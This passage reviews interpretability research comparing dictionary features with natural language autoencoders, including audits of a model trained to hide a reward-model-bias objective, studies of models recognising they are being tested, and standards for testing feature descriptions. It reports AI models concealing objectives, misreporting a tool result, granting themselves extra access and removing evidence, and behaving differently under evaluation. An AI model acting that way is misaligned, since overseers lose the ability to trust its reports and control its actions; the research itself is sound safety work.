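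It is less clear that the effect requires all three features. The philosophy feature alone, at double strength, produced one placeholder text in 90, and the confidence intervals for 1 of 90 and 7 of 72 overlap slightly. On Llama, three features at −10 broke 20.8 per cent of the practical answers, while one feature at −10 broke none. But at a strength that matched the size of the joint edit, the single feature broke 12.5 per cent and reduced word variety just as much, so most of the apparent joint effect on Llama may have come from size. On Gemma, a joint edit broke 58.3 per cent of practical answers and random directions of equal size broke 1.7 per cent, but that comparison did not include a single feature at matched size.

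The word "necessary" is also a problem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose these features because they were more active in introspective answers than in practical ones. The philosophy feature's average strength differed by only about 12 between the two groups, yet they subtracted 500 along its direction at every token. (The two numbers are comparable only if the original decoder direction has a length close to 1, as is common.) An edit that large pushes the activation far below the feature's zero, into states that probably no text produces, rather than removing something the soup recipe was using.

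The missing control is an ordinary joint ablation, which subtracts only what each feature contributes on each token. If the features are barely active while Qwen writes a recipe, ablating all three this way should change almost nothing, which would mean they weren't necessary for the recipe. If the recipe still becomes incoherent, the claim that the features are jointly necessary is much stronger.

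### Broken text that passes the checks

The usual detector in these experiments flags a completion if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or has at least 21 identical characters in a row. Badly degraded text can meet none of these conditions. At +500, the disclaimer feature made Qwen write "I ponder on the nature of self-examination and its implications" and then start again with nearly the same words. The detector flagged none of the 96 answers.

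This can turn broken text into apparent support for a label. Steering the three features upwards at +500 put philosophical words into 88.9 per cent of Qwen's practical instructions, and the detector again flagged nothing. But word variety fell to 0.35 of normal and none of the answers passed the stricter check, so counting philosophical words alone would have made the steering look successful when it wasn't. On Llama, steering a single feature put its typical vocabulary into 50 to 80 per cent of answers, depending on the prompt, and 83.3 per cent of them passed. Only the Llama result shows a feature bringing its theme into otherwise coherent writing.

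A common alternative is to measure how unlikely the steered text is under the unsteered model, on the assumption that broken text will be less likely. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this measure can favour the worse text. Repeated phrases score low because they are easy to predict, while a sudden change of voice scores high even if the writing is good. The disclaimer feature's contemplative answers scored 6.8 times the unsteered level, while another feature's endless loop of comma-separated words scored only 1.3 times that level.

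Their own control compares the proportion of distinct words in steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts. This catches recycled phrases but can miss other faults. One of the unrelated sets of three features scored 1.17 for variety, which is above normal, although the usual detector flagged over half of its completions. A researcher needs to use both checks and read a sample of the text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the thresholds of their stricter check by inspection and haven't yet compared it with human ratings.

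These findings also affect other steering results. In their study of refusals, Khan and colleagues discarded completions that were very short, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row or had extremely low probability under the unsteered model. This removed about 24 per cent of the data at layer 20. Text that repeated whole phrases could still have passed all three rules. The refusal rates describe only the completions that were kept.

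## Which kind of reading has served better in actual audits?

Most of the experiments so far began with a feature or an explanation researchers had already chosen. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model first has to find a reading worth testing, among thousands of activations and a dictionary that may hold millions of features. A tool could be useful for this search even if it is poor for establishing what a feature means, so this section looks at cases where researchers used both tools on the same model.

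### A model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this comparison on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to misbehave. Its hidden objective concerned reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Those researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending doctors. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

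The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers picked because it didn't know about the original experiment. It questioned the model, used whatever other tools it had in that run, and submitted a report. The audit succeeded only if the report went beyond noticing the chocolate and established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

In Bricken and colleagues' earlier version of this game, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the misbehaving model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their NLA and their sparse autoencoder on generic data, at the same layer.

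According to Anthropic's announcement of NLAs, agents with no access to the training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found explanations describing this as an example of "known reward model biases". The dictionary had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents reported no feature for the general idea of reward-model bias.

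Whether the NLA helped depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search all of it, the NLA still raised their win rate and the dictionary still didn't. When they could search only the pretraining text, which included the invented documents, they did well with search alone and the NLA added nothing. Agents did better with this smaller collection than with all the data. Given all the data, they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected misbehaviour to come from.

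So free text did better in this comparison, but its success rate was still low. If separate runs succeed independently, ten audits with an NLA would have a 72 to 80 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report. Outside an auditing game, the auditor would need a way to recognise a correct report without an answer key.

### How far the result generalises

Although the NLA was trained on generic data, it had an advantage because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started it from a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. An auditor of a real model would do the same, so the win is fair. But it doesn't show whether the verbalizer read the objective from a particular activation or supplied it from its own weights, as Li and colleagues' readers did with invented biographies. Running the same verbalizer on activations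 from an ordinary Haiku would help distinguish the two. If it still brought up reward-model bias, its text would be good evidence about the model it was copied from but poor evidence about the activation.

The researchers also knew which layer to examine. They trained both tools on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never the reward models behind them. Someone auditing a model for the first time wouldn't know which layer to choose.

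Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the older grading instructions undervalued evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with them, before freezing the instructions for all runs. Some change was probably necessary, because an agent without access to training data has little else to cite. But this one should most help agents using a tool that produces sentences naming the objective, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also built that tool.

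The audit also used only one target model with one planted objective. Agents didn't find significantly more odd habits with the NLA. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to reward-model bias.

Dictionaries do much better when they are trained on examples of the behaviour being audited. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. They collected activations from transcripts that showed each objective, subtracted the part that a shared reference dictionary could reconstruct, and trained a new sparse autoencoder on the remainder. Its features were 5 to 22 times as active on these transcripts as on controls. Suppressing these features cut the rate at which the objectives appeared from 100 per cent to zero. Suppressing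 them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength.

This is a stronger causal result than anything in the auditing game. But the autoencoder was trained on transcripts in which the hidden objective was already visible. The method can isolate and switch off a behaviour that an auditor has already found, whereas Sonnet had to identify the behaviour first.

### A hypothesis from text, a check from features

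Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the two kinds of reading together in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Automated tests had shown that Opus sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one case, the rigged calculation, the tool returned 492 but Opus reported its own answer, 491. Opus's instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

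The NLA's text suggested to the researchers that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and then looked back at that answer. They used an attribution graph to check this against particular features. An "ends in 91" feature, active while Opus read the question, competed with an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output and had more influence on the final answer.

The graph is an independent check in that it wasn't built from the NLA's text. But it is an estimate calculated from gradients, and Xie and Al-Moubayed found that such estimates can agree poorly with the effects of changing features. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether Opus then reported 492. The graph also doesn't test the NLA's references to deception, which matter most for safety. Two number features can explain where an answer came from, but they can't show whether the model registered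 that it was misreporting something.

### A fault traced to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. For one prompt that got a Russian answer, the NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

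Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In every case the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before Opus wrote anything in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This made them suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they found some when they searched the training data.

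The faulty training examples are good evidence of where the behaviour came from, and finding them is more useful to a developer than a steering result, because a developer can correct bad data. They are weaker evidence for the NLA's exact description. The activations may have represented a belief about the user's first language, or just a plan to answer in Russian. The examples could have taught either one, and either would make the verbalizer mention Russian.

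A dictionary may not have done worse here. The researchers argue that they could hardly have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle, and that seems right. But a sparse autoencoder, like the NLA, doesn't need a question, and a "Russian language" feature active throughout an English prompt would have been just as striking to anyone who noticed it. The NLA's advantage was that nobody had to search a list of active features.

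Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether dictionary features supported the NLA's explanations and found strong agreement, although it was hard to measure because the NLA's claims are often more specific than the concepts that features capture. For example, a feature for Korean history might support an explanation about a Korean dynasty, but it couldn't confirm the name of a king. The agreement is therefore reassuring about themes but leaves the details unchecked, and NLAs get details wrong more often than themes.

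### Does the model think it is being tested?

In the hidden-objective game, the researchers knew the right answer, and in the language case they could look for one in the training data. They have no such answer to check against for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Opus 4.6 apparently did when it declined to blackmail Kyle.

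To measure unspoken awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, used the NLA to explain the activation at each one, and had a model grade the explanations. They counted the whole transcript as showing awareness if the grading model flagged any of the 50. An explanation like "this is a safety evaluation context" counted, but one that only compared a question to those in a chemistry exam didn't. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grading model's verdicts matched theirs 97 per cent of the time.

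The rule of counting any of the 50 makes the percentages sensitive to small errors. If the grader wrongly flags each explanation with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag a transcript with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

An error rate of 0.1 per cent per explanation would falsely flag about 5 per cent of transcripts, and a rate of 1 per cent would falsely flag about 39 per cent. So the measure is useful only when compared with results from transcripts where the model shouldn't suspect a test.

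The researchers first made that comparison on 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The grader flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers took this 4 per cent as the approximate noise level. Measured awareness was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never voiced suspicion. According to Anthropic's announcement, the figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16 per cent on a test of whether the model destroys things while coding. On ordinary conversations from Claude's website it was below 1 per cent.

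Next, they steered Opus by subtracting its activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt stating that it was being tested, and adding the resulting vector at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the NLA's measure of it and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

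On the blackmail test, Opus voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands. But even the explanations for tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it. An NLA can therefore miss a thought that the model is in the middle of writing down, so a low NLA score is poor evidence that a model is unaware.

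### A belief, or a reaction to how tests look?

Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments detected something, but they argue that the results show only that some state tracks the difference between tests and deployment. That state might instead represent how artificial the prompt is, or the formatting of benchmarks, and it would respond to the same manipulations just as a belief about being tested would. In their view, none of the experiments checks whether the state is such a belief, as the NLA's output describes it.

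The realism edits are the easiest to explain this way, because they change exactly the features that make a prompt look artificial. The comparison with deployment is a little harder to explain this way, because it included conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks. These can look a lot like safety tests, but measured awareness was low there too, so alarming subject matter alone doesn't explain the results.

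Steering seems the best reply to the objection, since the researchers built the vector from a prompt that explicitly mentioned a test. On three evaluations, steering away from awareness also reduced how often Opus voiced suspicion, so the vector affected the model's own output as well as the NLA's. But a vector made this way would contain the *topic* of testing, whatever else it contained. An NLA that picked up the topic would write about evaluations, much as Jakkli and colleagues' oracle wrote about the sea after they added a pirate direction. The objection therefore still applies in a narrower form, because the NLA may be responding to the topic of testing even if it isn't responding to formatting.

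Suppose a dictionary had a feature labelled "being tested". A researcher could ablate it during the blackmail test and count how often Opus then blackmailed Kyle. If the number rose, Opus's restraint would have depended on the feature to some extent, which comparing transcripts can't establish. But removing a feature for "this story is fictional" or "someone is trying to trick me" might cause the same rise. The label would come from texts that activate the feature, and if most of those were benchmark questions, the label would have the same ambiguity as the NLA's text.

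A dictionary feature would strengthen the evidence that the model *uses* the information, but it would add little evidence that "belief about being tested" is the right description. Showing use doesn't strictly require a dictionary either, since the steering vectors in this study came from two prompts, and a researcher could make another by editing an NLA explanation.

### What each tool misses, and what it costs

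A dictionary can only express what its features cover, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the gaps are hard to predict. In the auditing game, the autoencoder lacked a feature for reward-model bias because training on generic data does little to produce one. An NLA can combine ordinary words to describe something rare. It may also be able to read information that a model stores in more complicated forms than directions, which sparse autoencoders may miss.

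NLAs could also miss information if some of what activations contain can't be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it. The researchers haven't seen this problem limit their audits, but an auditor who reads only text would have no sign that anything was missing.

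When a dictionary lacks the relevant feature, the auditor gets no answer, whereas a verbalizer nearly always produces one, though it may include made-up details.

A dictionary takes less computation to run than an NLA, but its output takes more human work to interpret. An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, which real audits often involve. A sparse autoencoder needs only a simple calculation for each activation, so it might be practical to use one to monitor a model throughout training. However, someone still has to interpret the features, and Šekrst and Geld point out that the attribution graph behind the Dallas experiment took a great deal of human effort for a single prompt.

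Averaging neighbouring activations before the NLA reads them reduces the compute needed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, this worked well for detecting when Qwen3-8B invented the result of a failed lookup. Detection improved with wider averages until they extended past the invented passage. Wider averages only made secret words harder to find, because the clearest trace of the word was at the start of the model's turn. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't tell in advance whether wider averages will help.

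### Later audits

Anthropic has kept using NLAs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, which one of the company's researchers co-wrote, describes them as common in audits before release. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one. Another investigation concerned an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that had given itself more access to a system than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The NLA's explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

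The same paper gives reasons to doubt that NLA explanations add much to a careful reading of the transcript. In tests that included judging a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, Qwen3-8B nearly always did better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the original text, so the NLA was extracting information that Qwen couldn't report. But Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The paper also cites a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other techniques for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. A stronger model can read a weaker one's transcripts, but a developer auditing its best model may not have a stronger one.

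Evaluation awareness has become more pressing since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a new model on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions generated text expressing suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. It adds that interpretability was one of several sources of evidence in Anthropic's safety assessment. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company's 2026 risk report describes its methods for measuring this awareness as imperfect and says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think.

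According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2 does more than count mentions of tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

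However, a judge who connects a readout to a choice is still interpreting a transcript. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes what Mythos does, or in which direction. Researchers could estimate this by steering Mythos away from awareness, as they did with Opus 4.6, and counting how many of those choices change.

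## What must a test include to support a claim about meaning?

Steering Mythos away from a state described as awareness of being tested wouldn't show that the description is right, because a state that represented something else might affect the same choices. To test the description, researchers need cases where competing descriptions imply different results.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", with one neuron making it choose the masculine "el". In the training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron might stand for "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from a profession, or just for "male". Switching it off on sentences about male doctors wouldn't show which, since the model should stop writing "el" either way, but a sentence about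 a male nurse could.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019) gives a general form of this requirement in *Severe Testing*, where she says that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted the claim had it been false.

### Three descriptions of one state

The following case is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. A dictionary has a feature labelled "the model thinks it is being tested", and an NLA explanation of the same activations contains the same sentence. The feature is active on tests and mostly inactive in ordinary conversations. At least three descriptions fit:

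- The model believes that someone is testing it.
- The prompt has the layout of a benchmark, such as a question with four lettered options.
- The prompt sounds artificial.

Most tests in the researchers' collection have all three properties and most conversations have none, so the activations fit each description equally well.

The researchers need a behaviour that depends on whether the model thinks it is in a test. They tell the model in every prompt to give distances in kilometres if this is a test and in miles if a real customer is asking. In half the prompts they swap the two units, so that a direction can't pass merely by promoting the word "kilometres". They count how often the model uses the unit reserved for tests.

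The researchers start with ordinary tests, which look like benchmarks and sound artificial. The model uses the test unit 90 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent after they ablate the feature. This drop doesn't favour the label over the other two descriptions, because any of the three would explain it. If the feature stands for the model's belief that it is in a test, the ablation removed that belief. If it stands for the layout or the artificial sound, the ablation removed a clue that the model was using to work out that it was in a test.

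The researchers write new prompts to decide between the tied descriptions, and they record what each description implies before they run anything. In the last two rows of the table, the operator has given the model good evidence that the customer is real.

| Prompt | Edit | If the feature is a belief | If it is layout or artificial sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, chatty message that the operator has credibly announced as a test | Ablate the feature | Test unit becomes rare | No change |
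| Real customer's question in multiple-choice layout | Clamp the feature to its usual strength on tests | Test unit becomes common | No change |
| Real customer's question that sounds contrived | Same clamp | Test unit becomes common | No change |

The "no change" entries in the last two rows depend on how the model behaves without the edit. Suppose it uses the test unit only 10 per cent of the time on both kinds of customer question. Then neither a benchmark layout nor an artificial tone in the question itself is enough to make the model act as if it were in a test, so adding an internal signal for either one shouldn't be enough.

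Suppose the rate falls from 90 to 25 per cent in the first row, and rises from 10 to 70 and from 10 to 65 in the others. Suppose also that random directions of equal length have no similar effect and the text stays coherent. This would support the label, because only the belief description implied this pattern. The fall in the first row is the same size as the fall on ordinary tests, but it is much better evidence. If the rates had hardly changed in any row, the label would have failed, and the test would not have distinguished between the other two descriptions. Prompts that gave the model only one of the two clues could then distinguish between them.

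Even the favourable pattern fits other descriptions of the feature. The feature might represent the topic of testing, which the researchers could check with a real customer who is asking about software tests. It might also represent "the operator has announced a test", which they could help check with unannounced tests that the model could recognise from other evidence. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about the experiment in which Anthropic's researchers changed "reward" to "penalty". The added vector may have worked much like a new sentence in the prompt, so the state could represent the instructions, or be a disposition towards some output, instead of a belief.

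### How much a result supports a description

An intervention supports a description to the extent that the description predicted the result and its rivals did not. For two descriptions $D_1$ and $D_2$ and a result $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(D_1 \mid E)}{P(D_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D_1)}{P(E \mid D_2)} \times \frac{P(D_1)}{P(D_2)}$$

On ordinary tests, we might give the fall in the test unit an 80 per cent chance whichever description is correct. The first ratio on the right is then 1, so the result shouldn't change our opinion of the descriptions. On the chatty, announced tests, we might give the fall an 80 per cent chance if the feature is a belief and a 5 per cent chance if it is layout. The result then favours the belief description over the layout one by 16 to 1.

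The same rule applies to the sentence in the NLA explanation. A researcher can change "the model thinks it is being tested" to "the model thinks a real customer is asking" and use the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. The researcher then adds the difference between the vectors on the announced tests and subtracts it on the customers' questions. If the rates change as they did for the feature, the sentence has as much support as the feature's label. A failure would be harder to interpret, though, because the reconstructor might have turned a correct sentence into a poor vector.

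A description also has to be specific enough to fail. Denamganaï points out that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, and proposes measuring how informative a description is by

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations for which description $c$ is true. With logarithms to base 2, a description that is always true scores 0, and one that is true of one activation in 1,024 scores 10. Denamganaï also notes that two contrary descriptions can both be false, so a description can beat every rival on a researcher's list and still be wrong.

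### Separating a test from the look of a test

Some prompts like those in the invented case already exist. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish tests from ordinary use. The standard probe's training data consisted of benchmark questions and users' chat messages. Another probe's training data also included two less typical kinds of prompt: users' messages that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which stood in for conversational tests.

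| Prompts | Standard probe answers "test" | Probe trained on all four kinds answers "test" |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue dataset | 0% | 100% |
| Users' messages | 0% | 0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the layout. When users' messages were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so tone wasn't the cause.

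The second probe's result seems to support the claim that the model represents being in a test, but doesn't establish it. The opening line of a dialogue need not contain any sign of a test, so the probe may simply have learned to recognise the dialogue dataset as well as benchmarks. Devbunova calls these prompts an approximation. A stronger experiment would need conversational prompts that contain real evidence of a test. It would also need an intervention, because neither probe shows whether Llama uses the information.

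A test also needs more than one wording of each prompt. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied directions that depend on a prompt announcing an evaluation, like the one Anthropic's researchers used to steer Opus. The ranking of models by evaluation awareness changed with the announcement used. Averaging over many announcements can fix this, but adding test questions can't. The paper also recommends reporting the score for every prompt and comparing it with the score of a direction that has no relevant content.

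### Three conditions, and a cheap procedure

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions that an NLA explanation should meet before anyone treats it as evidence of what a state does.

**Independence** requires a check that could refute the explanation and that the verbalizer can't have adapted to during training. The reconstruction score fails because the verbalizer was trained to raise it. Counting how often the model uses each unit after an edit would pass. Faithfulness is treated as a matter of degree, so an explanation earns credit in proportion to how many of its predictions come true.

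**Reference** means that the explanation must be about the state, not merely caused by it. Fire causes smoke, but smoke can't be wrong about fire the way a sentence can. An activation helps cause the verbalizer's sentence, but so do the verbalizer's prompt and the summaries it first learned from. Šekrst and Geld therefore want identifying and characterizing claims in separate fields, so that readers can see which of them the reconstruction score supports.

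**Stakes** means that the standard should be stricter when a mistake would do more harm. For exploratory work, separate fields and a published error rate may be enough. In an audit, a characterizing claim should pass an intervention test before it enters the record. Proponents of this standard would treat the error rate on claims that people can check as a lower bound on the chance that an uncheckable claim is false. That is too strong because, as they admit, the verbalizer may not make both kinds of error equally often, but the rate is still a useful starting point. If claims about the model's thinking were false as often as the 74.7 per cent that Dingeto measured for other claims, a test result 16 times as likely under a true claim as under a false one would raise the claim's probability from about 25 to about 84 per cent.

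Šekrst and Geld also suggest a way to intervene with little effort. A researcher edits the characterizing clause and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the clause no support, and the researcher marks the clause as unverified. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares the model's behaviour with what the clause implies.

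This would be clearly better than trusting explanations as written, and software could do much of it. However, the first step will set aside many clauses that may be true. Dingeto's similar test missed most topics known to be in the activation. The researcher also needs to decide how far the reconstruction must move to count. In Denamganaï's experiment, a light paraphrase moved the reconstruction much further from the real activation than a false claim did, so a small movement may reflect only the change of wording.

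The steering step leaves more important questions open. Like other steering tests, it shows what an added direction can do, but not what the original state was doing. An ablation on unedited prompts would be better evidence of that. The procedure also doesn't require prompts on which rival descriptions predict different behavior. Editing "is being tested" to "is talking to a customer" and steering on ordinary benchmark questions would give the same uninformative result as before. A researcher could improve the procedure by writing an edit for each rival, such as "the prompt is laid out like a benchmark", and running every edit on prompts where the predictions differ. The researcher should also repeat the test with an independent reconstructor, because the one that produces the difference was trained with the verbalizer.

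### Claims that are hard to refute

Dictionary features have problems of their own here. Lee and colleagues argue that causal interpretations often fail to be falsifiable, for three reasons:

- Editing a feature changes several behaviours at once, so its role stays unclear.
- The same edit has different effects on similar inputs.
- Several features affect the same behaviour, and researchers have no principled way to choose the real cause.

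They want a component that stays stable across contexts, effects that researchers can predict, and clear criteria for success and failure. One of their examples is a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

Only some of these problems make a claim unfalsifiable. If a researcher predicts that a feature will have the same effect on similar inputs and it doesn't, the prediction is refuted. But if nobody said beforehand which inputs the claim covered, its defenders can exclude every failure afterwards, which makes the claim unfalsifiable.

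*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that researchers can't replace a failed claim with a weaker one without saying so. In the invented case, the researchers might require the use of the test unit to change by at least 40 percentage points in every row. Rubin (2025) is sceptical of registering plans in advance and concludes that it doesn't make a test's severity easier to judge if researchers may depart from the plan. Thresholds are also useful only with prompts for which the rivals imply different results. In the ordinary tests, every rival implied the same result, so writing down the prediction wouldn't have helped.

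In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims and test them. In ten well-known interpretability papers, they found no section listing such assumptions and no test that met their standard of falsifiability, though three papers partly examined how their conclusions might change. They chose the papers deliberately, so these counts aren't an estimate for the whole field. A follow-up of 30 papers also found no such section, but the people coding the papers saw only abstracts and basic details, so they could hardly have found one.

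More usefully, they point out that steering relies on the dictionary's division of the activation without testing it. They cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. The researchers in the invented case should therefore repeat their test with another dictionary, which might split "being tested" into several features or lack it.

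### How many runs, and on which prompts

Results like "90 to 25 per cent" also need a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, starts by requiring researchers to state which inputs and which interventions their claim covers. The quantity they estimate is then an average over both:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

Here $X$ is an input from the stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from the stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. In the invented case, $X$ is a prompt, $I$ is the edit, and $Y$ is 1 if the model uses the test unit and 0 otherwise.

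If researchers fix the number of runs in advance, the simplest bound in the paper guarantees a margin of $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ when

$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 runs. If researchers test 1,000 features and report the best one, they should divide the allowed probability of error, $\delta = 0.05$, by 1,000, which raises the number to 2,120 runs per feature.

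This bound doesn't hold if researchers check the results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see. For that, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary can need far fewer runs than a simpler one. It took 102 runs to certify that restoring a set of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small recovered at least 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, while the simpler version took 1,875. To compare two explanations, researchers should test both on the same inputs and interventions, which usually makes the difference easier to detect.

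The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of runs. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of those units had a 10 per cent chance of having its value replaced with its value from another image, the simplified network agreed with the original 99.0 per cent of the time. When the chance was 50 per cent, agreement fell to 68.9 per cent. A steering result should likewise be reported with the range of strengths used.

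Asiaee says explicitly that these methods certify an estimate but do not show that the chosen measure captures the mechanism. In the invented case, 10,000 runs on ordinary tests would measure the fall in the test unit very precisely, but belief, layout and artificial sound would still explain it equally well.
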